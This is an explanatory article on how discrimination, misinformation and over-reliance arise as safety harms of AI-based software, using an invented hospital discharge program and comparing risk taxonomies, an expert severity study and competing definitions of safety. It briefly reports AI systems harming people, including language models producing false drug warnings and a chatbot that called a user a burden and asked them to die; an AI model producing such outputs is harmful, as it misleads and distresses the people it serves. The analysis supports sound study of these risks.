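# Discrimination, Misinformation and Over-Reliance as Safety Harms of AI-Based Software

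## What AI-based software is and how engineers describe harm

AI-based software is software in which at least one working part is a trained model rather than a set of rules written by a programmer. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples until the function's results fit them. Examples of AI-based software include voice assistants, driver-assistance systems and chatbots. The central part of a chatbot is a language model, which learned from text and produces text. AI-based software can treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason (discrimination) or give out false information (misinformation), and people can trust it more than its reliability warrants (over-reliance). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as unintended harms.

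AI-based software usually includes more than a model. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021), a survey of 248 studies, counts any software system as AI-based if at least one AI component enables some of its functions, so much of the system can be ordinary code. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes "programs", which people engineer, from "models", which are learned, but notes that the distinction is less clear now that AI also writes code. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a programmer can search hand-written code for the rule that rejected an applicant, whereas a model contains no such line and its behaviour depends heavily on the examples it learned from. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (2023) puts data quality first among the differences between these systems and other software.

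An invented example illustrates all of this. A hospital uses a program to arrange care for patients who are going home. Ordinary code collects the patient's record. One model, trained on past patients' records, scores how much follow-up care the patient is likely to need. A language model then drafts a short note that recommends a clinic visit, a phone call or no follow-up, and lists any medicines the patient should not take together. More ordinary code shows the note on a doctor's screen, with a button for signing it.

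### The people around the software

The language model in the hospital's program came from the provider, a company that trained it for general use. A medical software firm licensed that model, trained the scoring model itself and built the program around both. The firm is a downstream developer because it builds on a model that another company made. The hospital, which puts the program into use, is the deployer, and the doctor who signs the notes is the user. The patient, who does not use the program, is the affected person.

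Other writers divide the roles differently and may use the same word for different parties. The EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). Both the model company and the medical software firm fit this definition, and the Act also has the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into a system. The hospital is still a deployer under the Act. The article uses "affected persons" without defining it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these role definitions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, prefer to call the hospital the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a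 particular purpose. They call the person at the end of the chain the "recipient".

Each party also knows different things. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. Organisations at the end of the chain understand their own use best but may never hear of a weakness that somebody found further up. In the hospital example, the model company may know that its model sometimes invents facts about drugs, but it does not know that a hospital now prints such facts in patients' discharge notes.

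The affected person should be listed separately because AI-based software often harms people who never used it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found a more even spread using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Incidents harmed the public in 39% of cases, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with overlaps between the groups.

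However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the great majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. They attribute the difference to the nature of generative AI. The method may also have contributed, since the earlier team used language models to classify the incidents. All these counts also depend on which incidents reach the press and the databases, so they are a poor guide to how often each group is harmed. They do show that a developer who considers only users will miss many of the people at risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between an "AI subject", who bears the harm, and an "AI actor", the organisation that provides or deploys the system and is the one able to prevent it.

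### Hazard, failure, harm and risk

Safety engineers had terms for accidents long before AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for writers of safety standards, limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. This physical definition has no obvious place for a lost job or a refused loan. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely used hazard analysis method, uses a broader concept of "loss". A loss can involve anything that people with a stake in a system value, including a reputation or sensitive information. Harm in this wide sense is a loss or injury that someone suffers.

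A hazard precedes a loss. Leveson and Thomas define it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers can control the release. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city is, which they can't control. For the hospital, a hazard would be that patients go home without the follow-up care they need. Some of those patients recover anyway, perhaps because a relative notices the fever in time, but the hospital can't count on that.

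Hazards are easy to confuse with their causes. Leveson and Thomas classify "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as causes because each concerns one part of the system, whereas a hazard is a condition of the whole system. AI practitioners use the term more loosely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias that harms or benefits some groups disproportionately. For a hospital using the model, that output is the behaviour of one component and therefore a cause, but the company that trained the model can reasonably call it a hazard because the model is its whole system. Both can be right because the analyst chooses where the system ends, and the sensible boundary includes whatever the designers can control.

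In engineering, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements, and accidents can happen without any such failure. The Mars Polar Lander was a spacecraft designed to brake with its engines and shut them off on touchdown. When its legs unfolded, the sensitive detectors in them produced a false signal. This was normal for those detectors, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the landing software treated the signal as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Each part had worked as its makers intended. Trained models are prone to the same problem because their requirements often specify only average performance. A scoring model can reach the accuracy its developers asked for and still be badly wrong about a small group of patients.

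Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's guide breaks the probability down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Some made-up figures show how these fit together. Suppose 1,000 patients a month go home with a note that contains a drug warning, and one warning in a hundred is false. Ten patients then have a false warning in their notes. If doctors catch nine of the ten, one patient a month goes home on the wrong medicines:

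1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the doctors stop reading the notes, the last factor rises from 0.1 to 1 and the number of patients rises to ten, even though the software has not changed. Severity is separate from frequency, since a false warning about a vitamin tablet and one about a heart drug can be equally frequent but have very different effects on the patient.

The analysis should therefore include the doctors' reading. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "risk source" for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, including what human users do or fail to do.

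### Three harms in one hospital

The hospital's program can harm a patient in four steps: something goes wrong upstream, the software produces an output, a person acts on it, and the patient suffers. Discrimination, misinformation and over-reliance can all follow this sequence.

Software discriminates when it treats people in a particular group worse, or performs worse for them, without justification. Suppose patients who speak a minority language at home have used the hospital less over the years, so their records contain less information. The scoring model, trained on such records, gives them lower scores than equally ill patients with fuller records. Their notes recommend a phone call where other patients' notes recommend a clinic visit. The doctors follow the notes, and more of these patients come back with complications that a visit would have caught. A doctor reading a single note would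 see nothing odd, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many patients.

In the misinformation case, the language model produces a false warning that two of a patient's medicines are dangerous together. The doctor believes it and stops one of the medicines, and the illness it was controlling returns. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, argues that wrong information cannot harm anyone directly and is only one element in a chain of causes. That describes the drug warning well, since it caused no harm until the doctor acted on it. The argument is less convincing for an insulting or degrading sentence, which can hurt the reader directly.

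Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, or giving the software a task it should not have. A third patient's temperature rises on the morning he is due to leave, after the program has already collected his record, and the note it writes recommends no follow-up. The doctor has fifteen people to send home before noon and signs the note without opening it. Anyone who compared it with the ward chart would have seen the mismatch. The patient returns within the week with an infection.

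These labels overlap more than the examples suggest. The doctor who stopped the medicine read the note with care, but she also over-relied on the program because she accepted a wrong output. Li and colleagues found the same overlap in incidents where someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court. They recorded both a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement from a language model, and improper use, because the person had not checked it. They judged that the harm required both the false statement and the failure to check it.

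### Accident and intent

Nobody in the hospital meant any harm, which distinguishes these cases from malicious use, the most common failure that Li and colleagues recorded (198 of their 499 incidents). Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes, fabricated images, video or audio of real people, which the perpetrators used for fraud, political deception and sexual humiliation. In those incidents the software often did what its user wanted. A saboteur who planted false drug warnings in the hospital's program could injure the same patient in the same way as the accidental warning did, but the chain of causes would start with a person trying to do damage.

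The word "misuse" blurs this distinction. ISO/IEC's guide defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, and the AI Act has a very similar definition. Neither definition requires malice. For example, Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to approve an AI's suggestions will at some point stop judging them and merely rubber-stamp them.

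Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, call false information misinformation when no one means harm by it and disinformation when someone shares it to cause harm. Wardle (2019) later described misinformation as false content that people share without realising that it is false or misleading. The same claim can therefore be either, depending on what the person sharing it knows and intends. Someone who invents a story about a vaccine to frighten people is spreading disinformation, and a worried parent who believes the story and forwards it is spreading misinformation.

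The hospital's false drug warning is misinformation by this test, because neither the companies nor the hospital intended to deceive anyone. If a user has the same language model write false drug warnings for a campaign against a rival manufacturer, the result is disinformation. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) uses "misinformation" for both deliberate and accidental falsehoods, because the two are hard to tell apart when nothing is known about the author's intent. A doctor reading a false warning on a screen has the same difficulty, since the wording would be identical whether a model had made a mistake or a saboteur had typed it in.

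## How risk classifications place the three harms

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential list of language model risks, also separates accidental from deliberate falsehoods. It puts accidental ones under "misinformation harms" and deliberate ones under "malicious uses", and places discrimination and over-reliance in two other categories. The separation of the three harms in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the largest current collection of AI risks, comes from this scheme.

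### Weidinger's six areas

The 2021 scheme has six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. A revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), kept six areas under slightly different names and divided them into 20 kinds of risk.

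Each area has its own mechanism. Discrimination arises when a model faithfully reproduces unjust patterns in its training text. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset for testing the safeguards of language models, draws on the scheme and restates the mechanisms for two other areas. Misinformation arises because a model assigns a high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality statements. Human-computer interaction harms arise from applications such as chatbots, which engage a person in conversation. A person can over-rely on a chatbot partly because it talks like a human being.

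The 2022 version describes over-reliance only as something that can follow when people treat a system as human. It also marks over-reliance as "anticipated", whereas it marks every entry under discrimination and misinformation as "observed". The "anticipated" label is now out of date because court filings have since included invented citations.

The areas overlapped from the beginning. In the 2022 version, the human-computer interaction area includes a chatbot that promotes stereotypes by presenting itself as a woman or as a member of an ethnic group, although the result is a form of discrimination. The misinformation area includes a model that presents a majority opinion as fact and so pushes minority views aside.

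### Building the Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) set out to bring together existing lists of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. They complain that people use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal data or a government watching its citizens.

The team searched research databases in April 2024 and found 17,288 distinct records, including suggestions from experts. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine learning to rank the records by likely relevance and to determine when to stop. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74 frameworks. From these the team extracted 1,725 risks, in the original authors' wording where possible.

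The researchers sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick an existing scheme, try to place their material in it, look for themes in whatever does not fit, and change the categories until everything relevant has a place. To sort the risks by subject, they started from Weidinger's 2022 scheme. One author coded 100 risks, then another 100, then the remaining 577 in the database at the time, and the scheme was changed after each round. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned technical failures, security attacks, and competition or weak governance. The final version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, and still places the three harms in separate domains.

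That separation is weak evidence that the three harms are distinct, because the team began with a scheme that already separated them. Three of the 74 frameworks also come from Weidinger's own group. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting scheme acts as a "lens" on everything coded with it, but they chose this one partly because its categories, such as misinformation and bias, were common in other taxonomies.

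A second scheme sorts the same risks by cause. It grew out of a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and has three parts:

- **Entity** is whoever or whatever causes the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other", which includes interactions between the two.
- **Intent** is whether the outcome was expected or unexpected when someone or something pursued a goal.
- **Timing** is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

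Intent and timing also have an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Every risk gets exactly one value for each part. Across the database, the original sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment.

### What the subdomains contain

Six of the 24 subdomains directly concern the three harms. The table gives the share of frameworks that include each subdomain and the cause those frameworks list most often.

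| Subdomain | What it covers | Share of frameworks | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment of people or groups, and unfair portrayals of them | 63% | AI (71% of risks) |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Software that works less well for some groups because of its design or training data | 16% | AI (59%) |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Falsehoods that a system produces or spreads by accident, and the beliefs that result | 37% | AI (87%) |
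| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised falsehoods that leave people without shared facts | 16% | Other (41%) |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI, emotional or practical dependence on it, and use in situations it cannot handle | 33% | Human (45%) |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing important decisions to AI, or losing control to it | 34% | Other (50%) |

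The shares count mentions in frameworks and do not measure how often people suffer each harm. They also depend on which frameworks Slattery and colleagues included. The team left out those about a single type of risk, such as unfair decisions, or a single sector, such as medicine. A low share therefore means that general frameworks tend to omit the subject, even if specialists have written a great deal about it.

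Over-reliance is split between subdomain 5.1, which also includes a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot, and subdomain 5.2, which also includes the gradual loss of the ability to think a problem through. Neither includes the opposite mistake, under-reliance, in which a person rejects a correct output. The closest match is subdomain 7.4, lack of transparency, in a different domain. Its description mentions users who distrust or refuse a system they cannot understand.

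### Classifying the hospital's failures

The false drug warning is the easiest of the hospital's three failures to classify. The language model produced the warning, so the entity is AI. Nobody wanted a false warning, so the failure was unintentional, and the warning reached the patient after deployment. The failure falls under subdomain 3.1.

The low scores for patients who speak a minority language are harder to classify. The scoring model produced the scores, which suggests AI as the entity, but Slattery and colleagues count a poor choice of training data as a human cause. The harm was unintentional. Its timing is "other" because the medical software firm trained the model on thin records before deployment and the patients missed their clinic visits afterwards. Subdomain 1.3 fits because the scores were less accurate for this group, and subdomain 1.1 also fits because the patients received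 worse care than others who were equally ill.

In the third case, the doctor signed a note without opening it. This was an unintentional human act after deployment, and 5.1 is the natural subdomain. But the note was also wrong because it relied on an out-of-date record, so a coder who focused on the software could choose 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. If the hospital had told its doctors that they no longer needed to read the notes, 5.2 could also apply.

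How an event is classified depends largely on who describes it, because the Repository's coders followed each author's presentation of a risk and tried not to infer anything more. "The software gave a false warning" would go under 3.1, and "the doctor trusted a warning without checking it" would go under 5.1, although both sentences can describe the same incident.

### Where other frameworks draw the lines

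Four of the frameworks in the Repository divide the same ground in different ways.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in 2024. It has separate entries for harmful bias, "confabulation" (its term for hallucination), "information integrity", and "human-AI configuration". The last covers both over-reliance and aversion to algorithms. Information integrity concerns the wider supply of information and covers deliberate campaigns as well as accidental falsehoods.

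*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) classifies harms by their effects on people. It divides discrimination among three classes: allocative harm, such as a refused loan; representational harm, such as a demeaning portrayal; and quality-of-service harm, when a product works badly for some groups and requires extra effort from them. It places misinformation under harms to society and has no separate class for over-reliance.

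IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which the Repository includes in a 2025 version, sorts risks largely by where in the system they arise, so it lists bias in training data separately from bias in outputs. It classifies both hallucination and "over- or under-reliance" as output risks, even though reliance is something a person does with an output.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie et al., 2024) classifies harms by what is lost or damaged, such as health, money, reputation or rights.

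The next table shows which subdomains Slattery and colleagues found in each framework.

| Framework | 1.1 Discrimination | 1.3 Unequal performance | 3.1 False information | 3.2 Loss of shared reality | 5.1 Over-reliance | 5.2 Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shelby and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
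| Abercrombie and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four classifications include discrimination and over-reliance in some form. Abercrombie and colleagues probably have a gap under 3.1 because they list losses. A false statement is not itself a loss, so their list has an obvious place only for the statement's effects on a person or a society.

Some of the other gaps come from the coding. NIST's entry on bias mentions unequal performance between groups and languages, yet the table has "No" under 1.3. The Repository's coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so an entry that combines unfair treatment with unequal performance counts only once. The 16% share for 1.3 is therefore probably too low. Similarly, the coders probably put NIST's information integrity entry in 4.1, which covers disinformation and influence at scale, since they found that subdomain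 in the NIST profile.

### Categories of different kinds

The hospital cases were hard to place partly because the three names describe different sorts of thing. Discrimination is a result for people, misinformation is a property of an output, whether or not anyone reads it, and over-reliance is a behaviour of users. A single case can therefore involve all three, just as a road accident can involve ice, speeding and a broken leg, and better definitions will not remove this overlap.

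One sentence from a hospital's language model could involve all three harms. If the model falsely states that patients from a certain ethnic group tolerate a painful condition well and need less medication, that statement is misinformation. A doctor who accepts it has over-relied on the model, and patients who go home in pain because of it have suffered discrimination.

The objection needs some refinement, because the subdomains cover more than their names suggest. Subdomain 1.3 concerns how well software performs for different groups, which engineers can measure before anyone suffers a loss. Subdomain 3.1 covers false output, the beliefs it creates and the harm that follows when people act on them. Subdomain 5.1 likewise covers both misplaced trust and its consequences. Each category is named after one point in the causal chain but extends towards the harm, so the categories overlap at the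 end of the chain even when they start at different points.

Slattery and colleagues describe the domain scheme as a classification of effects in their summary, but elsewhere they call it a catalogue of "hazards and harms", which is more accurate. They also say that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span several of them. Only the causal scheme's categories are mutually exclusive, through its "other" option.

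The mixture of kinds of risk also affects the figures for causes. The original authors attributed 87% of the risks in 3.1 to AI, but for 5.1 they attributed 45% to humans, 23% to AI and 32% to other causes. Slattery and colleagues suggest that experts disagree more about over-reliance, or that it is more complex. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that an AI system produces the false output by definition, while reliance requires both a person and a system.

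Nobody has yet shown that independent users can classify new risks reliably. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested this, and they recommend doing so. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. The paper reports agreement of 91% to 100%, but those figures are for decisions about which documents to include. One small sign that a test would find disagreements is that the coders marked 9% of the risks in subdomain 3.1 as intentional, although it is supposed to contain only accidents.

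### The case for a shared checklist

A list can be useful even if its categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and a checklist needs to cover every danger at least once. Overlapping items may make a reviewer repeat some work, but if an item is missing, the software may go into use with a problem unnoticed. The median framework in the Repository covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20, so a team that relies on one older list could easily miss something.

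The medical software firm could check for each of the three harms separately. For discrimination, it would compare scores across groups of patients. For misinformation, it would check the drug warnings against a reliable source, and for over-reliance, it would observe whether doctors open the notes. No single check would have found all three failures. It matters little which heading the firm uses for a false warning that a doctor believed, as long as somebody examines both the warning and the doctor's response.

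Overlap between the categories is a bigger problem when researchers use them to count real incidents. If they give each incident only one label, a false warning that a doctor accepted doesn't count toward the over-reliance total when it is labeled misinformation. If they allow several labels, the totals add up to more than the number of incidents.

Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. This gap in the checklist matters for these three harms. In the hospital, the number of patients on the wrong medicines depends on how many warnings are false and how many of those the doctors catch. A firm that assessed misinformation and over-reliance separately could approve both without ever working out their combined effect.

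### How experts rated the three harms

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), estimated severity by questioning 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Five members of the core team had also worked on the Repository. The study adopted the Repository's 24 subdomains, so its results depend on those categories and cannot confirm them. Its supplement describes the subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, which the Repository paper denies.

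Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

In the scenario where organisations and governments carried on as they were, false information ranked fifth of the 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.44, just below the 3.49 shared by the top three. On average, the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Discrimination ranked outside the top five, and over-reliance ranked 20th. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective countermeasures, the expected severity of every risk fell. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for only five risks, none of them among these three harms, but it was still more than 5%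 for all 24.

The high score for false information may partly reflect concern about deliberate deception. The definition the experts saw covers falsehoods that AI systems spread "inadvertently", and fraud and political disinformation have their own subdomains. Yet one expert justified a severe rating with the cost of scams in Australia, and another argued that false information keeps fascist governments in power. Saeri and colleagues published only selected comments, which don't show how many experts went beyond the definition or how much this raised the score.

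Over-reliance ranked much higher, at eighth, when all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that their severity scale missed something the experts cared about. The design of the scale supports the second explanation. It describes levels of harm in ten areas, including "differential treatment", which suits discrimination, and "democratic norms", which explicitly mentions misinformation campaigns. It has no area for lost skill or misplaced trust, so experts had to rate over-reliance by other losses, such as deaths or money. One expert cited lawyers who had submitted invented material to courts, which is equally a case of false information, and put the cost of a single case at $10,000 or more.

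Another problem, raised by an expert on unequal performance, was that the severity scale didn't specify what to compare a harm with. For example, doctors estimate kidney function with a formula, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. The expert wondered whether to compare this harm with a perfect test or with the realistic alternative, an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. Two experts who agreed on every fact about the formula could therefore score it differently.

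All these ratings come from people who study AI risks, some of whom volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that these raters may be more worried than experts in general and have no track record of accurate forecasting. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages, although the small differences near the top mean little.

The panel also rated how responsible seven groups are for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all 24 risks, developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies received a median rating of 4 or 5. Users and people affected by AI decisions received "moderate" at most, although the experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable. For the hospital, this would place the main responsibility on the model company and the regulator, with much less on the doctor and the patient. The experts also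 rated health care as highly vulnerable to both discrimination and over-reliance.

Such uniform ratings do little to show who should deal with which harm. The study combined three questions in one score: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. The written comments are more specific. On discrimination, one expert held users more responsible than the makers of general-purpose models, because nobody can trace a particular unfair output to a particular training decision. Another pointed to the cloud companies, whose prices determine whether smaller firms can afford to check for bias. On over-reliance, an expert accepted that developers have primary responsibility "in some sense", but noted that the organisations that buy their models can ignore even effective safeguards and often have reason to.

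## Whether the three count as safety harms

Engineers defined "safety" long before anyone applied the word to biased or untruthful software. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Harm has the same physical meaning as in ISO/IEC's guide, covering people's health, property and the environment. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, uses the same definition of safety. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes this definition as its baseline, partly because companies often cite compliance with these standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

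The word "unacceptable" matters as much as the list of harms. A safe system may still occasionally injure someone, and what counts as acceptable varies between industries and depends partly on value judgements.

### Which cases pass the physical test

Discrimination passes this test when it injures someone. The hospital's scoring model passes because patients who speak a minority language miss clinic visits and develop complications. A driver-assistance system that recognised most pedestrians but often missed people in wheelchairs would pass too. Hiring software that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity usually fails, since a rejected applicant loses a salary but suffers no injury or property damage. A refused loan or a demeaning picture usually fails for the same reason.

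Likewise, only some false information counts as a safety harm. The false drug warning does, as does a chatbot's advice to wait until morning with chest pain. A wrong tax deadline does not, because it may cost the user a fine but injures nobody. Over-reliance counts when a driver trusts the software and stops watching the road, but not when a student gives every essay to a chatbot and never learns to write.

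The test therefore applies to outcomes, and each of the three harms has some outcomes that meet it and some that don't. Whether discrimination is a safety matter under IEC 61508 depends on the software. It is for the scoring model, but usually isn't for the hiring tool.

Even the physical definition has unclear boundaries. Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in the traditional meaning of harm to health. The definition that safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf uses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* covers "monetary assets" as well as human lives and the natural environment. Under her definition, false investment advice that wipes out someone's savings would count. The rejected job applicant is still a doubtful case, because she misses out on income rather than losing money she already had.

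### Adding psychological harm

Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on the less tangible harms of AI. Both then contributed to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), which answers with a partial yes. It proposes covering psychological as well as physical harm, but leaving out "systemic" harm, meaning widespread damage to communities and social structures. It counts algorithmic discrimination and the spread of misinformation as systemic.

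The paper's case for psychological harm uses social media as a precedent. Evidence linked the platforms to depression, addiction and disordered eating, and lawmakers responded. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". Chatbots have since caused distress too. When one user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, it called the user a burden on society and asked them to die.

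Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes frustration, but a program is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable. They argue that existing methods could also handle psychological harm, and they sketch a diagram that links toxic chatbot output to its causes, its effects and the measures that could prevent either.

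They give two reasons for leaving out systemic harm. The first is that it is hard to assess. A risk assessment has to identify a harm, estimate how likely and severe it is, and judge whether that level is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so testing a model's outputs won't reveal them. For example, it would be very hard to measure how much a single chatbot contributes to a decline in trust in elections. The second reason is that including systemic harm would make safety engineers responsible for preventing almost every undesirable outcome, which would overload the discipline and blur its purpose.

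The practical reason is convincing for the decline of trust in elections but much less so for discrimination by a particular program. The medical software firm can count how often equally ill patients in two groups get a clinic visit, and how many later return with complications. Fearnley and colleagues list racial bias in access to health care among the systemic harms, but a patient who misses treatment because of it suffers an ordinary physical injury. Their category includes both the faults of individual programs and the injustice of a whole society, and the difficulty of measurement applies mainly to societal injustice.

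Some discrimination would also still count as a safety harm because it causes psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues mention people whom badly designed systems denied care, falsely accused of owing money or caused to be wrongly arrested, and reasonably suppose that these people suffered psychologically. By the same reasoning, biased hiring software would be unsafe if it distressed enough applicants. But distress is a poor measure of what an applicant loses, since one who never learns why the software rejected her may feel only mild disappointment, even though she has lost the same job.

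Over-reliance fits the proposal better. Fearnley and colleagues include "cognitive atrophy", the weakening of mental abilities, among the psychological harms that safety assessments should look for. The harm to the student who never learns to write could therefore count. Fearnley and Habli also cite research linking over-reliance on chatbots with depression and loneliness.

Fearnley and colleagues want developers to consider harms that fall outside safety too. They place these under "ethical AI", a wider category that covers social, political and economic harms as well as physical and psychological ones. In their scheme, a system must be safe to be ethically acceptable, but being safe isn't enough.

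### Counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This definition covers any kind of harm, whether a death, a lost job or a stereotype, so work to reduce discrimination, misinformation and over-reliance qualifies.

They argue against two narrower views. One limits AI safety to catastrophes that future systems might cause, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They choose among the definitions by asking which would best explain why existing research belongs together and which would do most to reduce harm.

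On the first question, they point out that small and large harms often have the same causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition of safety limited to catastrophes would separate the two. One limited to engineering would exclude theoretical work that many people regard as central to the field, such as the study of whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

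To answer the second question, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another considers only future catastrophes, and a third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the others automatically neglect some useful projects and experts. They also reply to the worry that a broad definition would draw effort away from catastrophic risks, arguing that the first community will still give priority to work on those risks if it prevents the most harm.

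This comparison favours their view partly because they stipulate that the first community ranks projects by merit. A real funding body could adopt the broad definition and still choose badly. A small regulator might achieve more by concentrating on a few harms that its staff understand. The argument is stronger as a case against excluding projects in advance than as a prediction of what institutions would do with a wider definition.

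The definition also leaves open what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable. Debates about whether fairness is measurable at all may therefore fall outside the field, as may questions about who should have the power to make decisions with AI or how to do justice to people it has already harmed. A bank that tells a rejected applicant how its software reached the decision may be respecting a right to an explanation without preventing any future harm.

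The table applies these definitions to six cases.

| Case | IEC 61508 | Fearnley and colleagues | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores a group of patients too low, and they miss treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No | Only through her distress | Yes |
| A false drug warning leads a doctor to stop a needed medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
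| A chatbot gives a wrong tax deadline, and the user pays a fine | No | Only through the user's distress | Yes |
| A driver trusts the software, stops watching the road and crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A student relies on a chatbot and never learns to write | No | Probably, as cognitive atrophy | Yes |

The disagreement in the last column is smaller than it looks because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, whereas IEC 61508 concerns product safety. A researcher who studies fair hiring could work in AI safety by their definition, even though the hiring software she studies poses no unacceptable risk under IEC 61508.

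### The model and the system around it

Other writers focus more on what has to be safe than on which harms count. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, working rules and surroundings. A model on its own can be reliable or unreliable, but nobody can tell whether it is safe without knowing where and how people use it.

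Dobbe uses two examples to illustrate that a reliable component doesn't guarantee safety and isn't always necessary for it. A very accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

This view makes over-reliance central, since the harm from false drug warnings depends on how many the doctors catch. Dobbe also objects to leaving users to deal with the problem, because they often can't recognise a malfunction. Once developers know that a model produces made-up facts, they can foresee the harm and should share responsibility for preventing it.

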